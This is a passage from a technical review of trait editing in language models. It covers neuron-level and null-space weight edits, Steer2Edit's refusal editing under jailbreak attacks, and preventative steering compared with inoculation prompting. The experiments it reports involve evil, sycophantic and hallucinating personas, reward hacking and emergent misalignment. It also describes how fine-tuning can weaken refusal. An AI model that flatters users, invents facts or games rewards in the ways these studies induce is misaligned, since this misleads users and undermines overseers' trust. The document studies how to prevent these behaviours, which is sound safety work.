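With the weighted variant, lowering extraversion and raising neuroticism reduced maths scores the most, by 17.9 and 11.4 points respectively. Zheng and colleagues suspect that these traits share more neurons with reasoning, and propose excluding neurons that respond strongly to reasoning tasks. The traits themselves may instead cause some of the loss, since a model acting anxious or withdrawn could give up on a problem sooner.

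They scored only the trait they were editing, so spillover into the other four traits is unknown. In *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured spillover for the same ten values as Jin and colleagues. They select the neurons whose output vectors point most closely along or against a value's direction. If a selected neuron is pushing the activation towards the value, they strengthen it by a fixed proportion, and if it is pushing away, they weaken it.

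This produced stronger target effects than Jin and colleagues' method on all ten values in Llama-3-8B. Both methods scored 64.1% on general knowledge, compared with 65.7% for the unedited model. Average spillover was lower than with Jin and colleagues' method, and the remaining spillover mostly affected related values. But Yang and colleagues count only increases in other values and treat decreases as zero, so an edit that made a model value achievement more and kindness less would show no spillover onto kindness.

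Changing the activations of a few neurons is still equivalent to adding a steering vector, the sum of each neuron's output vector times the change in its activation. A developer can therefore calculate in advance how far the edit will shift activations along another trait's direction, and leave out the neurons that contribute most to that shift. Neither study tried choosing neurons this way.

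## Null-space constraints on weight edits

Unlike freezing weights, a null-space constraint lets an edit change any entry of a weight matrix, but it limits which inputs the change affects. The developer collects inputs that the edit should not affect and finds the directions perpendicular to all of them, which form their null space. An edit that acts only on those directions leaves the matrix's outputs for the protected inputs unchanged. Researchers developed the method for correcting facts, and there is little evidence that it can contain spillover from trait edits.

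### A layer as a table of keys and values

Fact editors treat *W*, the matrix through which an MLP writes to the residual stream, as a lookup table. The neurons' activations are the key *k*, and the output is the value *v* = *Wk*. When the model reads "The latest Olympic Game was held in", the key encodes the subject and the relation, and the value helps produce "Paris".

To change the answer, an editor first searches for a value *v*\* that makes the new answer likely. The missing part is *r* = *v*\* − *Wk*. The editor then adds a matrix Δ to *W* so that the same key produces something close to *v*\*:

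Δ = *r* *k*ᵀ / (*k* · *k* + *λ*)

The ridge term *λ* keeps the change small. On any other key *k*′, the edit adds *r* × (*k* · *k*′) / (*k* · *k* + *λ*), so spillover is proportional to the overlap between the two keys.

### AlphaEdit's projection

In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) remove the overlap with keys that should be preserved:

1. Run the model on text to preserve and record the keys at the layer. Fang and colleagues used 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. The keys form the columns of a matrix *K*₀.
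2. Apply a singular value decomposition to *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ. This gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much the preserved keys extend along it.
3. Keep the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01 as the columns of a matrix *U*, and form the projector *P* = *UU*ᵀ. Multiplying a key by *P* removes the part that lies in directions the preserved keys use.
4. Compute the edit from the projected key.

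For a single new key, the result is:

Δ = *r* (*Pk*)ᵀ / (|*Pk*|² + *λ*)

A preserved key *k*₀ has *Pk*₀ = 0, so its output stays the same however strong the edit is. For many edits at once, the formula becomes:

Δ = *R K*₁ᵀ*P* (*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ*P* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ*P* + *I*)⁻¹

Here *K*₁ holds the new keys, *R* holds the missing parts of their values, and *K*ₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The formula penalizes changes that would disturb those earlier edits. The projector depends only on the preserved keys, so the developer computes it once.

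Suppose keys have two coordinates, the preserved key is (1, 0), the new key is (0.8, 0.6) and the ridge term is 1. The projector keeps only the second coordinate, so *Pk* = (0, 0.6). The table gives the change in each key's output as a share of the wanted change *r*:

| Edit | New key | Preserved key |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1 / (1 + 1) = 50% | 0.8 / (1 + 1) = 40% |
| Constrained | 0.36 / (0.36 + 1) = 26% | 0% |

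The constraint removes all the spillover onto the preserved key and about half of the target effect. A smaller ridge term restores the target effect but increases spillover onto unlisted inputs. With no ridge term, both edits achieve the full change on the new key, but the constrained edit is 1.67 times as large. An unlisted input with key (0, 1) would then receive 167% of the wanted change, compared with 60% from the unconstrained edit. If the new key lies in the preserved span, as (2, 0) does, its projection onto the null space is zero and the edit has no effect at any ridge setting.

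### Leakage across successive edits

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, an earlier method that only penalises changes to preserved keys. The edits still affected facts about related subjects. The model ranked the correct answer higher on 89.5% of these facts before editing and 67.9% afterwards, compared with 51.6% after editing with MEMIT.

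*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) explains that the guarantee holds only approximately. A large set of preserved keys usually extends a little in every direction, so its exact null space contains only the zero vector, and AlphaEdit therefore treats small eigenvalues as zero. If the preserved keys in the example were (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05), the eigenvalue for the second coordinate would be 0.005, which is below the cutoff. The constrained edit would then change the output for each preserved key by about 2% of *r*. A hundred edits pushing the output the same way would add up to more than twice the change any one of them was meant to make.

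Liu and colleagues measured this leakage as the total change in the outputs for the preserved keys. Over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's. BetaEdit restores the penalty on changing those outputs, to limit the leakage that the projector allows. It also recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits so that the protected set includes the keys of earlier edits.

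After 300 edits to Llama-3-8B, 97.3% of AlphaEdit's edits and 96.8% of BetaEdit's were successful. After 5,000 edits, applied one at a time, AlphaEdit's success rate had fallen to 0%, while BetaEdit's was 89.0%. After 10,000 edits, BetaEdit's success rate was 73.2%, and the edited model scored 57.4% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 10% for models that had collapsed. Removing either of BetaEdit's two changes made Llama-3-8B collapse by 5,000 edits.

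*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) independently confirmed the original scores at 2,000 edits but also found that the method broke down by 5,000. Its success rate there was 49.0%, no better than chance on a test that compares only two answers. Liu and colleagues got 0% because they required the new answer to be the model's top choice. The method also failed on Gemma-2-2B, probably because that model rescales the MLP's output after the edited matrix, which breaks the assumption that the edit's effect is additive.

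Suresh and Hariharan tested Llama-3-8B on a mix of unsafe requests and harmless ones that sound unsafe. Its score held until about 5,000 fact edits, then dropped sharply. Other abilities declined at about the same point, so the drop may reflect general damage more than a specific effect on refusal. The researchers also found that text generated after editing was often incoherent, even at 2,000 edits, where the probability scores looked excellent. They could not tell whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this. Such incoherence would matter a great deal for a trait edit, because personality shows in generated text.

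### Why traits are harder than facts

Questions about a single fact, such as where the Olympics took place, are few and differ from nearly all other inputs, so much of their key may lie outside the preserved span. A trait, however, affects almost every answer. A developer who wants blunter feedback on essays also wants the model to read the essay, follow the user's instructions and write grammatically as before. The new behavior and the preserved ones involve the same input, and therefore the same key. Because the constraint fixes the layer's whole output for a protected key, the developer has to choose between editing that key and protecting it.

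Adding more ordinary conversation to the preserved set weakens the edit. If a new key has length 1, the ridge term is 1, and the preserved keys cover 99% of the new key's squared length, the edit achieves 0.01 / 1.01, or about 1%, of the wanted change.

Null-space editing, like gating, suits traits that should change only on recognisable inputs, such as refusal of harmful requests. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, used it to edit refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They took activations from harmful prompts as the new keys, the MLP's outputs on refusals as the new values, and activations from ordinary instructions as the preserved keys. They edited the MLP of one layer, a third of the way through the model, then measured refusal of harmful requests under two jailbreak attacks.

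Average refusal rose from 49.9% to 50.3%, falling by 0.4 points under one attack and rising by 1.1 under the other. Accuracy on maths, programming and common-sense questions fell from 35.5% to 35.0%. A similar edit for truthfulness in Llama-3-8B lowered accuracy on a benchmark of common misconceptions from 40.3% to 39.9%. Sun and colleagues conclude that null-space constraints are too restrictive for controlling behaviour.

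This edit did almost nothing, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. Sun and colleagues did not run the same edit without the projector, with a smaller ridge term, or at several layers. Fang and colleagues edited five layers of Llama-3-8B, so Sun and colleagues' adaptation was weaker than the original even before the constraint took effect. Sun and colleagues also label the refusal results "n=10" without defining n. It probably means ten answers per prompt, since rates such as 69.6% cannot come from ten answers in total, but the precision of the results is unclear.

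To help separate the explanations, a developer can compute |*Pk*|² / |*k*|², the share of each new key that survives the projection, before generating any text. If the share is close to zero, the constraint is the obstacle. If it is large, the choice of layer or the strength of the edit is more likely the cause.

### Steer2Edit's component edits

Sun and colleagues' own method restricts the output of the edit instead of its input. It starts from steering vectors, one for each attention block and one for each MLP, and uses them to decide how to change individual attention heads and MLP neurons. Each component has a matrix *W*ᵢ that writes to the residual stream. The method adds a rank-1 change:

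Δ*W*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ *v*ᵢ *k*ᵢᵀ

- *v*ᵢ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, so the edit can change the component's output only along the trait direction.
- *k*ᵢ points along *W*ᵢᵀ*v*ᵢ, so the edit responds to the inputs that already make the component write along the trait direction.
- *λ*ᵢ is the strength, which depends on *g*ᵢ, the cosine between the steering vector and the component's output for its average input.

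Substituting *k*ᵢ into the formula shows that the edit multiplies the component's existing output along the trait direction by a constant and does not change its output in any perpendicular direction. Components that already push towards the trait push harder, and those that push against it push less or start pushing towards it.

The strength follows a threshold rule:

*λ*ᵢ = sign(*g*ᵢ) × max(|*g*ᵢ| − *ρα*, 0) / (*ρ*(1 − *α*))

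With *ρ* = 0.2 and *α* = 0.8, values in the range that suited Llama-2's attention heads, the threshold is 0.16. A head with *g* = 0.10 stays unchanged, one with 0.20 gets a strength of 1, and one with −0.20 gets −1. The threshold limits the edit to a few components. For refusal and truthfulness, these were mostly attention heads. Shortening a model's reasoning required changes to many MLP neurons.

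On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the edit raised refusal under attack from 49.9% to 88.2%, and average accuracy on the three ability tests fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. Sun and colleagues also counted refusals of harmless requests that merely sound risky, which gives a direct measure of spillover:

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Added harmless refusals per added harmful refusal |
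|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 49.9% | 60.1% | – |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 60.5% | 65.8% | 0.54 |
| Steering, strength 1.5 | 80.1% | 76.0% | 0.53 |
| Steer2Edit | 88.1% | 66.4% | 0.16 |

Stronger steering left the ratio unchanged, whereas the component edit cut it by about two thirds, so the improvement in containment does not come from a weaker edit. Part of the improvement may come from tuning, since Sun and colleagues tried more than a hundred settings for their own method and chose the best on separate data.

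Responding only to relevant inputs seems to matter. Replacing *k*ᵢ with the component's average input left refusal almost the same (87.9%) but reduced average ability to 21.8%. Removing the part of the rule that leaves most components unchanged made the model stop refusing almost entirely and lose most of its ability.

The loss of ability varies by model. In Llama-2-70B, refusal under attack rose from 66.6% to 97.0%, but average ability fell from 51.8% to 35.7%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also accepts images, refusal rose from 73.9% to 98.2% and ability fell only slightly, from 76.6% to 76.0%.

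Sun and colleagues did not test personality traits or measure changes in traits other than the target. As with ordinary steering, the edit would also shift any trait that overlaps with the steering vector, unless a developer first removed that overlap.

### Giving a trait a factual key

Another approach represents a trait as a set of facts about the model itself. In *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) wrote 12 questions for each side of the four scales in the Myers-Briggs personality test. One question is whether emotional appeals or factual arguments are more persuasive, and its answer begins "I usually feel more persuaded by". The edit makes "factual" the next word, using "I" as the subject in the way a fact edit would use "France".

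They used r-ROME, a method that changes one matrix by a rank-1 update for each question:

Δ = *r* *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

Here *C* is the covariance of ordinary keys. It acts as a softer projector, making the edit respond less to directions in which ordinary keys vary a lot. If ordinary keys in the two-coordinate example had a variance of 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, the edit would achieve the full change on (0.8, 0.6) and 38% of it on (1, 0), compared with 80% on (1, 0) without the weighting. Since no direction is blocked, the edit always achieves its target on the new key.

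Hwang and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate how strongly each reply in an everyday conversation expressed the trait, from 0% to 100%. These are the gains over the unedited model, in percentage points, averaged over the eight traits:

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 to 23,000 examples | 15 | 6 |
| Self-referential edit | 12 | 5 |
| Prompt describing the trait | 11 | 22 |
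| Edit and prompt together | 21 | 25 |

The edit takes 12 examples and about 27 seconds, and it nearly matches fine-tuning. In the larger model, however, a prompt alone was about four times as strong. The edit's biggest gain was for "thinking", a preference for logic over feeling, which rose from 36.5% to 62.0% in Qwen, where the prompt did not raise it.

For most traits, ratings of naturalness and coherence in Qwen stayed level or improved. The exception was "perceiving", a preference for spontaneity over planning, for which naturalness fell from 4.08 to 3.64 out of 5, coherence from 4.06 to 3.78, and the score on a programming test from 0.14 to 0.10. Hwang and colleagues report the same decline in Mistral, but their Mistral table contains the same 27 numbers as their Qwen table. That looks like a copying error, so the evidence for the decline comes from one small model.

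The paper does not report whether editing one trait shifted the others. When introversion and thinking were edited together, both scored slightly higher than when edited alone (66.5% and 65.2%, compared with 63.6% and 62.0%), so the two edits did not cancel out. Edited models were also harder to push towards the opposite trait with a prompt on three of the four scales. This resistance is useful if the trait should hold everywhere, but it is spillover between contexts if users should be able to choose another personality.

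Keying every edit to "I" creates a problem already described for fact editing, where edits that share a subject interfere with one another. Null-space methods work best when each edit has its own subject. When Liu and colleagues instead keyed edits to the last word of the prompt, which many prompts share, only 54.7% of edits to Llama-3-8B succeeded after 300 edits, compared with 96.8% when they keyed each edit to its subject. By 2,000 edits the model had collapsed.

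Interference of this kind could explain two of Hwang and colleagues' results. Going from 12 to 16 questions lowered extraversion in Qwen from 52.4% to 47.5%. Replacing r-ROME with MEMIT, which solves for all the questions together, cut the average gain in Qwen from 12 points to 2. Hwang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to MEMIT's rigid way of generalising. But if 12 nearly identical keys must each map to a different word, the best joint solution is a compromise that fits none of them well. Measuring the overlap between the 12 keys would show which explanation is right. It would also show how much room a null-space constraint would leave for the edit, since "I" appears in a large share of the conversations a developer would want to preserve.

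## Preventative steering during training

Fine-tuning examples often show an unwanted trait alongside the change a developer wants. For example, friendly answers may also flatter the user, and examples that teach new facts may teach the model to state things it doesn't know. Preventative steering reduces the pressure to learn the trait. The developer adds the trait's direction to the model's activations throughout training and stops adding it afterwards. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, in their work on persona vectors.

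### How the method works

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, use the following version, which closely follows the original:

1. Ask the model questions that invite the unwanted trait, once under a system prompt that requests the trait and once under a neutral system prompt.
2. Have a judge score both answers for the trait from 0 to 100. Keep the pair only if the first answer scores at least 50 and the second scores below 50.
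3. From the kept answers, compute a trait direction *d* for each layer as the usual difference between average activations.
4. Fine-tune as usual, but steer with *αd* at one layer, at every token of every training example. In Qwen2.5-7B, they steer at the 20th of 28 layers. Only the LoRA weights change during training.
5. After training, stop adding *d*.

If the vector already pushes the model towards the trait, the example answers become more probable without any change to the weights, so training needs to change the weights less.

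A simplified model with one number shows what to expect. Let *a* be the amount of the trait that the weights produce, and let *t* be the amount that best fits the training examples. With the vector active, the total is *a* + *α*, so training reduces a loss such as:

loss = (*a* + *α* − *t*)²

The loss is smallest when *a* = *t* − *α*. Suppose the model starts at *a* = 1. Training would then leave it at the following levels once the developer removes the vector:

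| Steering coefficient | Examples that show the trait (*t* = 4) | Harmless examples (*t* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 5 | −1 | −4 |

A coefficient of 3 exactly cancels the effect of training on the trait examples. With a smaller coefficient, the network still learns some of the trait, and with a larger one, the trait falls below its starting level. On harmless examples, any positive coefficient lowers the trait. The simplified model predicts whether the trait rises or falls better than it predicts the size of the change, because a real network can learn a trait along many directions and training may stop before the weights fully compensate.

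### Learning new facts

Chen's group tested preventative steering in follow-up experiments that taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, each phrased as 20 question-and-answer conversations. A model can't distinguish a true fact it has never seen from an invented one, so learning such facts can also make it more likely to invent things.

They compared preventative steering with ordinary fine-tuning followed by steering against hallucination. At the coefficients below, both methods returned the hallucination score to its starting level of about 20 out of 100:

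| Method | Steering coefficient | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 93% |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |
| Steering after fine-tuning | 2.0 | 37% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by 87 points. Preventative steering reduced this gain by 14 points, and steering after training reduced it by 56. MMLU accuracy stayed almost the same with preventative steering but fell substantially with steering after training.

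Steering after training probably does more damage because it affects every answer, including those that use the new facts. Steering against uncertain claims would also make the model less willing to state something it learned only recently. With preventative steering, no vector is applied when the model answers. However, the experiment covers only one model and one unwanted trait, and the researchers steered at every layer, unlike Grant and colleagues.

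### Harmless training data

The same group also applied preventative steering while training on two datasets that do not teach the unwanted traits, one of correct medical answers and one of answers the model had written itself. Evil scores stayed near zero, sycophancy and hallucination scores fell to about zero, and MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

The self-written answers are the cleaner test because ordinary fine-tuning on a model's own answers should barely change it. Nearly all of the drop in flattery must then come from the vector, as the simplified model predicts. Most developers would welcome this drop, but it still counts as spillover.

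The same overshoot is less desirable for a trait that developers may want to keep. Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on optimistic answers, which raised its optimism score from 77.7 to 88.7. With preventative steering, the score after training was 67.5, about 10 points below the starting level. With inoculation prompting, which replaces the vector with a written request for the trait, it was 78.5.

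A developer should compare the finished model with the original, because comparing it with an ordinarily fine-tuned model would make the optimism result look like a success. Adding the vector without evidence that the data teach the trait is itself a trait edit.

### Inoculation prompting at matched strength

In inoculation prompting, the developer trains the model on examples that include an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, and drops the instruction after training. Two 2025 papers whose titles begin *Inoculation Prompting* developed the method at the same time, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model wrote in capitals but mostly not in Spanish.

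Anthropic's summary of Wichers and colleagues' work describes preventative steering as a variant of inoculation prompting. It also reports that how strongly an inoculation prompt brings out a trait only noisily predicts how well it protects against that trait, and that in some cases the protection weakens with more training epochs.

To compare the side effects of preventative steering and inoculation prompting, Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 4,681 malicious answers written entirely in capitals. A good defence should block the malice but let the model learn the capitals, which are harmless. They adjusted the strength of preventative steering with the steering coefficient, and that of inoculation prompting with the number of prompts. Training picks one prompt at random for each example, and a larger set of prompts protects less.

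Matching the methods by how much of the capitalisation the model still learned gave a coefficient of 2 for preventative steering and a set of three prompts for inoculation prompting. On the questions used for matching, the model with no defence had an evil score of 91.9 and wrote 99.4% of letters in capitals. Preventative steering reduced these to 37.5 and 50.8%, and inoculation prompting reduced them to 31.5 and 54.8%. Both methods removed roughly 60% to 65% of the unwanted trait, but also about half of the capitalisation, a harmless habit in the same data.

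Results on a second set of questions show the trade-off at other strengths:

| Defence | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Preventative steering, coefficient 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Preventative steering, coefficient 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| Preventative steering, coefficient 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Preventative steering, coefficient 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Preventative steering, coefficient 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
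| Inoculation prompting, five prompts | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| Inoculation prompting, three prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| Inoculation prompting, one prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

Preventative steering is most selective when it is weak. At a coefficient of 1, it removes a third of the evil score and almost none of the model's harmless habit of writing in capitals. Five inoculation prompts remove the same amount of evil but reduce the capitals by 16 points. At a coefficient of 3, steering leaves 20% of the evil score but only 12% of the capitals, so it suppresses the capitals more than the evil. Neither method removed nearly all of the evil without also removing most of the capitals.

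The ranking of the two methods depends on the training recipe. Grant and colleagues trained on all the tokens, including the user's message and the inoculation prompt. When they trained on the answers only, three inoculation prompts let 75.1% of the capitals through instead of 54.8%. In the matching run on ordinary malicious data, the evil score was 23.9 with the prompts and 33.9 with preventative steering. Inoculation prompting also did better on two of the three other models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, inoculation prompting lowered the evil score from 90.9 to 0.9, while preventative steering lowered it to 55.8. The two methods' side effects were only loosely matched there, because the prompt also blocked somewhat more of the capitals.

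### How the vector changes the training signal

Training follows the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change to each activation would raise or lower the loss. Grant and colleagues computed the cosine between the trait direction and the direction of activation change that would lower the loss. The examples push the model towards the trait if the cosine is positive and away from it if the cosine is negative.

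At the start of training on malicious data, the cosine with the evil direction was +0.0122. Adding the evil vector changed it to −0.0214, so the same examples pushed the model away from the trait. The inoculation prompts lowered it only to +0.0023, and it was +0.0145 with unrelated prompts. Small cosines are normal in a space with thousands of dimensions.

After training, activations also showed the difference. Compared with the original model, their component along the evil direction was 5.7 higher with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.2 higher with inoculation prompting, but 7.0 lower with preventative steering. (Grant and colleagues measured all three without any vector or prompt.)

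One experiment tested whether the gradient's component along the trait direction matters by changing it directly during one epoch of training, with no steering vector added. Forcing the component to point away from the trait gave an evil score of 0.5, compared with 90.0 for ordinary training. Forcing it towards the trait gave 97.7 even on harmless data. The same changes along a random direction had no effect.

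However, the gradient along the trait direction explains only part of the protection. Deleting this gradient component during ordinary training left the evil score at 89.6, so the model can learn the trait through other directions. Deleting it while the steering vector was active raised the evil score from 23.6 to 43.2, so the protection weakened but did not disappear. The next section covers methods that delete the trait direction from the activations or gradients.

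In the simplified model, the loss is lowest when the vector supplies exactly what the examples require, and with a stronger vector, training moves the model in the opposite direction. Grant and colleagues found such a minimum at a coefficient of about 0.75, close to where the cosine changes sign. That coefficient should therefore have been enough to keep the trait at its starting level, but the evil score was still 63.3 at a coefficient of 1, fell to 33.3 at 2 and reached 2.8 only at 9. The coefficient with the lowest loss is thus too low to use, probably because the model also learns the trait along directions that the vector doesn't cover.

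### Vectors for other traits

The direction of the steering vector matters, because an arbitrary disturbance during training gives little protection. When Grant and colleagues replaced the evil vector with a random vector or a sycophancy vector of the same length, the models kept 98% and 95%, respectively, of the evil score that ordinary training produced. Training does push back against a random vector, but training on the malicious examples was not moving the model in that vector's direction, so there was nothing to prevent.

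Some vectors also protect against a second trait. On sycophantic data, the evil vector at a coefficient of 5 lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2. On malicious data, the sycophancy vector at the same coefficient lowered the evil score only from 91.7 to 81.4. In Ong and colleagues' matrix, the side effects of ordinary steering are often asymmetric in the same way. Blocking one trait during training can therefore also block part of another that the developer wanted the data to teach.

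The gradient cosine predicted this asymmetry before any fine-tuning. It needs only a few hundred training examples, so testing a vector in advance takes little compute. In Qwen3-4B, it also predicted that preventative steering would work against pirate speech, where the score fell from 95.2 to 2.5, and fail against hallucination, where the score went from 99.2 to 98.5. But the test can be wrong. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine for hallucination changed sign as hoped, yet preventative steering lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0, even at a coefficient of 9.

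Extracting the vector can also fail. Qwen3-4B refused to play an evil assistant, and the judge rated none of its 1,000 answers as evil. The resulting vector separated refusals from ordinary answers and gave no protection. Grant and colleagues got a working vector by running Qwen3-4B on malicious answers that another model had written.

### Traits the model already has

In the simplified model, the final level of the trait, *t* − *α*, doesn't depend on its starting level. Grant and colleagues tested this by first fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on malicious data until it scored 91.7 for evil, then training it on the same data again with each defence. Preventative steering at a coefficient of 2 left the score 61.0 points lower than a second round of ordinary training did, while inoculation prompting left it only 0.7 points lower.

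The reduction grew with the coefficient, from 8.9 points at 0.5 to 88.4 points at 9. It was always within 2.8 points of the amount the same coefficient had prevented in a fresh model. So the final score depended on the coefficient and hardly at all on whether the model already had the trait.

Inoculation prompting did slightly better with a single fixed prompt. When training started from a model with a moderate evil score of 34.3, single prompts lowered the final score by an average of 4.8 points relative to ordinary training, while preventative steering lowered it by 28.2 points. One explanation is that an already malicious model predicts malicious examples well, so a prompt can do little to make them more predictable. The steering vector shifts the model's activations regardless of how predictable the examples are.

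Preventative steering may therefore correct a trait that earlier training instilled, even when the developer has only bad data to train on. For the same reason, it can also weaken traits that belong to the model's ordinary character. The evidence for inoculation prompting is stronger when a developer wants to block only what the new data teach and keep the trait at its existing level.

### Side effects on refusal

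Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether blocking one trait changes how a model handles harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on hallucinated or sycophantic answers, with coefficients from 0 to 3, and ran three safety benchmarks on the results. The table shows the hallucination runs. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests in HarmBench, one of the benchmarks, that the model complied with:

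| Model | Attack success, coefficient 0 | Attack success, coefficient 3 | Hallucination score, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the change in refusal came at coefficients up to 1.25, where every model still scored above 96% for hallucination. MMLU accuracy and coherence barely changed, so a developer who checked only the target trait and general ability would have missed the change in refusal.

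This side effect made the models safer, perhaps partly by undoing damage from fine-tuning. Training on hallucinated answers seems to have badly weakened refusal, since models trained on sycophantic answers had attack success rates of only 8%, 20% and 48%. Tang and colleagues did not run the safety benchmarks on the original models, so it is unclear from their results whether steering restored the earlier level of refusal or exceeded it.

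With the sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller and the benchmarks gave conflicting results. In Llama, HarmBench attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench attack success ended where it began, but XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues trained each setting once and report no confidence intervals, so the smaller changes may be noise. The drops for hallucination are much less likely to be noise because they were large and appeared in all three models.

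These tests also help explain why preventative steering worked so well in the fact-learning experiment. There, hallucination was a side effect of learning true facts, and a modest vector was enough to prevent it. When the training answers are made up, single-layer preventative steering has removed only a small part of the trait.

### When the training context returns

Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* that inoculation prompting's apparent success comes partly from the model learning to show the trait only when the training prompt is present.

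Grant and colleagues found that the results of both methods depended somewhat on context. Under a system prompt different from the one used in training, the evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 after preventative steering and from 31.6 to 1.2 after inoculation prompting. The score of the model without a defence fell by only 6.7 points. A test that changes the system prompt can therefore make either defence look better than it is.

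Researchers in a supervised fellowship programme compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting on four kinds of task: a maths exercise that taught sycophancy, deliberately false trivia answers, reward hacks, and a toy exercise with two or three languages. Preventative steering suppressed the unwanted trait at least as well as inoculation prompting on all four. When the researchers put the inoculation prompt back after training, the models trained with preventative steering generally showed less of the trait than those trained with inoculation prompting. The exception was the reward-hacking task, where both groups showed similarly little misalignment.

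This test favours preventative steering, because the steered models never saw the prompt in training and couldn't have learned to associate the trait with it. The researchers also ran the equivalent test for steering, which is to add the vector back. But the evil vector brought out little misalignment even in models trained without a defence, so the result gives little evidence about whether the steered models have a hidden trait. Preventative steering still has a practical advantage, because users can type something that resembles an inoculation prompt but can't add a vector to the activations of a model they reach through a chat window.

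The results also depended on the prompts the researchers used to extract the sycophancy vector. A vector from prompts close to the maths task suppressed sycophancy almost completely, while one from more general prompts did worse than inoculation prompting. Sycophancy here meant agreeing with a user's wrong answer. The researchers checked correctness only on problems where the user had proposed no answer, so a model that stopped agreeing without pointing out the mistake would have scored well. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculation prompting rarely produces genuine corrections on a rebuilt version of such a benchmark.

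The strongest objection to the comparison concerns emergent misalignment. With no defence, only 2.6% of answers were misaligned after training on false trivia and 1.4% after training on reward hacks, and both methods lowered these rates to zero. A commenter pointed out that the rates came from the standard eight questions. A rate of 1.4% could come from a single question that draws bad answers 11% of the time, and sampling more answers to the same questions wouldn't show what happens on others. In Betley and colleagues' original work, the misalignment rate was about two thirds lower on a separate set of questions that they had fixed in advance. The two misalignment tasks therefore can't show which method is better, or whether either was needed. The objection does not affect the language task, which has large effects and doesn't use those questions.

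Vectors can also be combined. In the language task, where the training answers were in Spanish, French and German, adding the Spanish and French vectors together left a model that answered almost entirely in German. Subtracting the vector of a wanted trait during training strengthened that trait, although this failed with the evil vector on the trivia task. A developer could also subtract a vector to protect a wanted trait that the defence would otherwise weaken, such as the capitals in Grant and colleagues' data.

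### Comparisons on more tasks

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on nine combinations of a wanted and an unwanted trait, in models from five families. For emergent misalignment, it used 48 questions fixed in advance. On average, preventative steering suppressed more of the unwanted trait and inoculation prompting kept more of the wanted one, but the results varied greatly between tasks and the confidence intervals were wide.

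The difference was clearer for traits that a prompt can't bring out. Three of the nine tasks involved such traits: a cipher the model didn't know, hate speech that it refused to write, and sycophancy in a base model, which follows instructions unreliably. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods on these tasks. Preventative steering worked on the cipher and hate speech tasks but failed on the sycophancy task.

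Riché and colleagues also propose replacing the vector with a LoRA adapter. They train the adapter on examples of the unwanted trait, freeze it while a second adapter learns the task, and then discard it. The simplest version suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly than preventative steering but kept less of the wanted trait. A version that learns when to apply the frozen adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and still suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly.

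After inoculation prompting, the unwanted trait could reappear under prompts that nobody would expect to trigger it, including prompts that forbade the trait or shared a keyword or sentence structure with the inoculation prompt. The simplest adapter produced no new triggers of this kind in the three tasks examined most closely.

A small amount of clean data can reduce such leaks. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied datasets in which 95% of the examples showed both the wanted and the unwanted trait, and 5% showed only the wanted one. They gave the clean examples varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait, and repeated these examples until they made up a quarter of training. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt. Averaged over six tasks, models trained this way showed less of the unwanted trait and more of the wanted one than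 models trained with ordinary inoculation prompting. Repeating the clean examples with the inoculation prompt still attached helped less, so the varied prompts contributed to the improvement.

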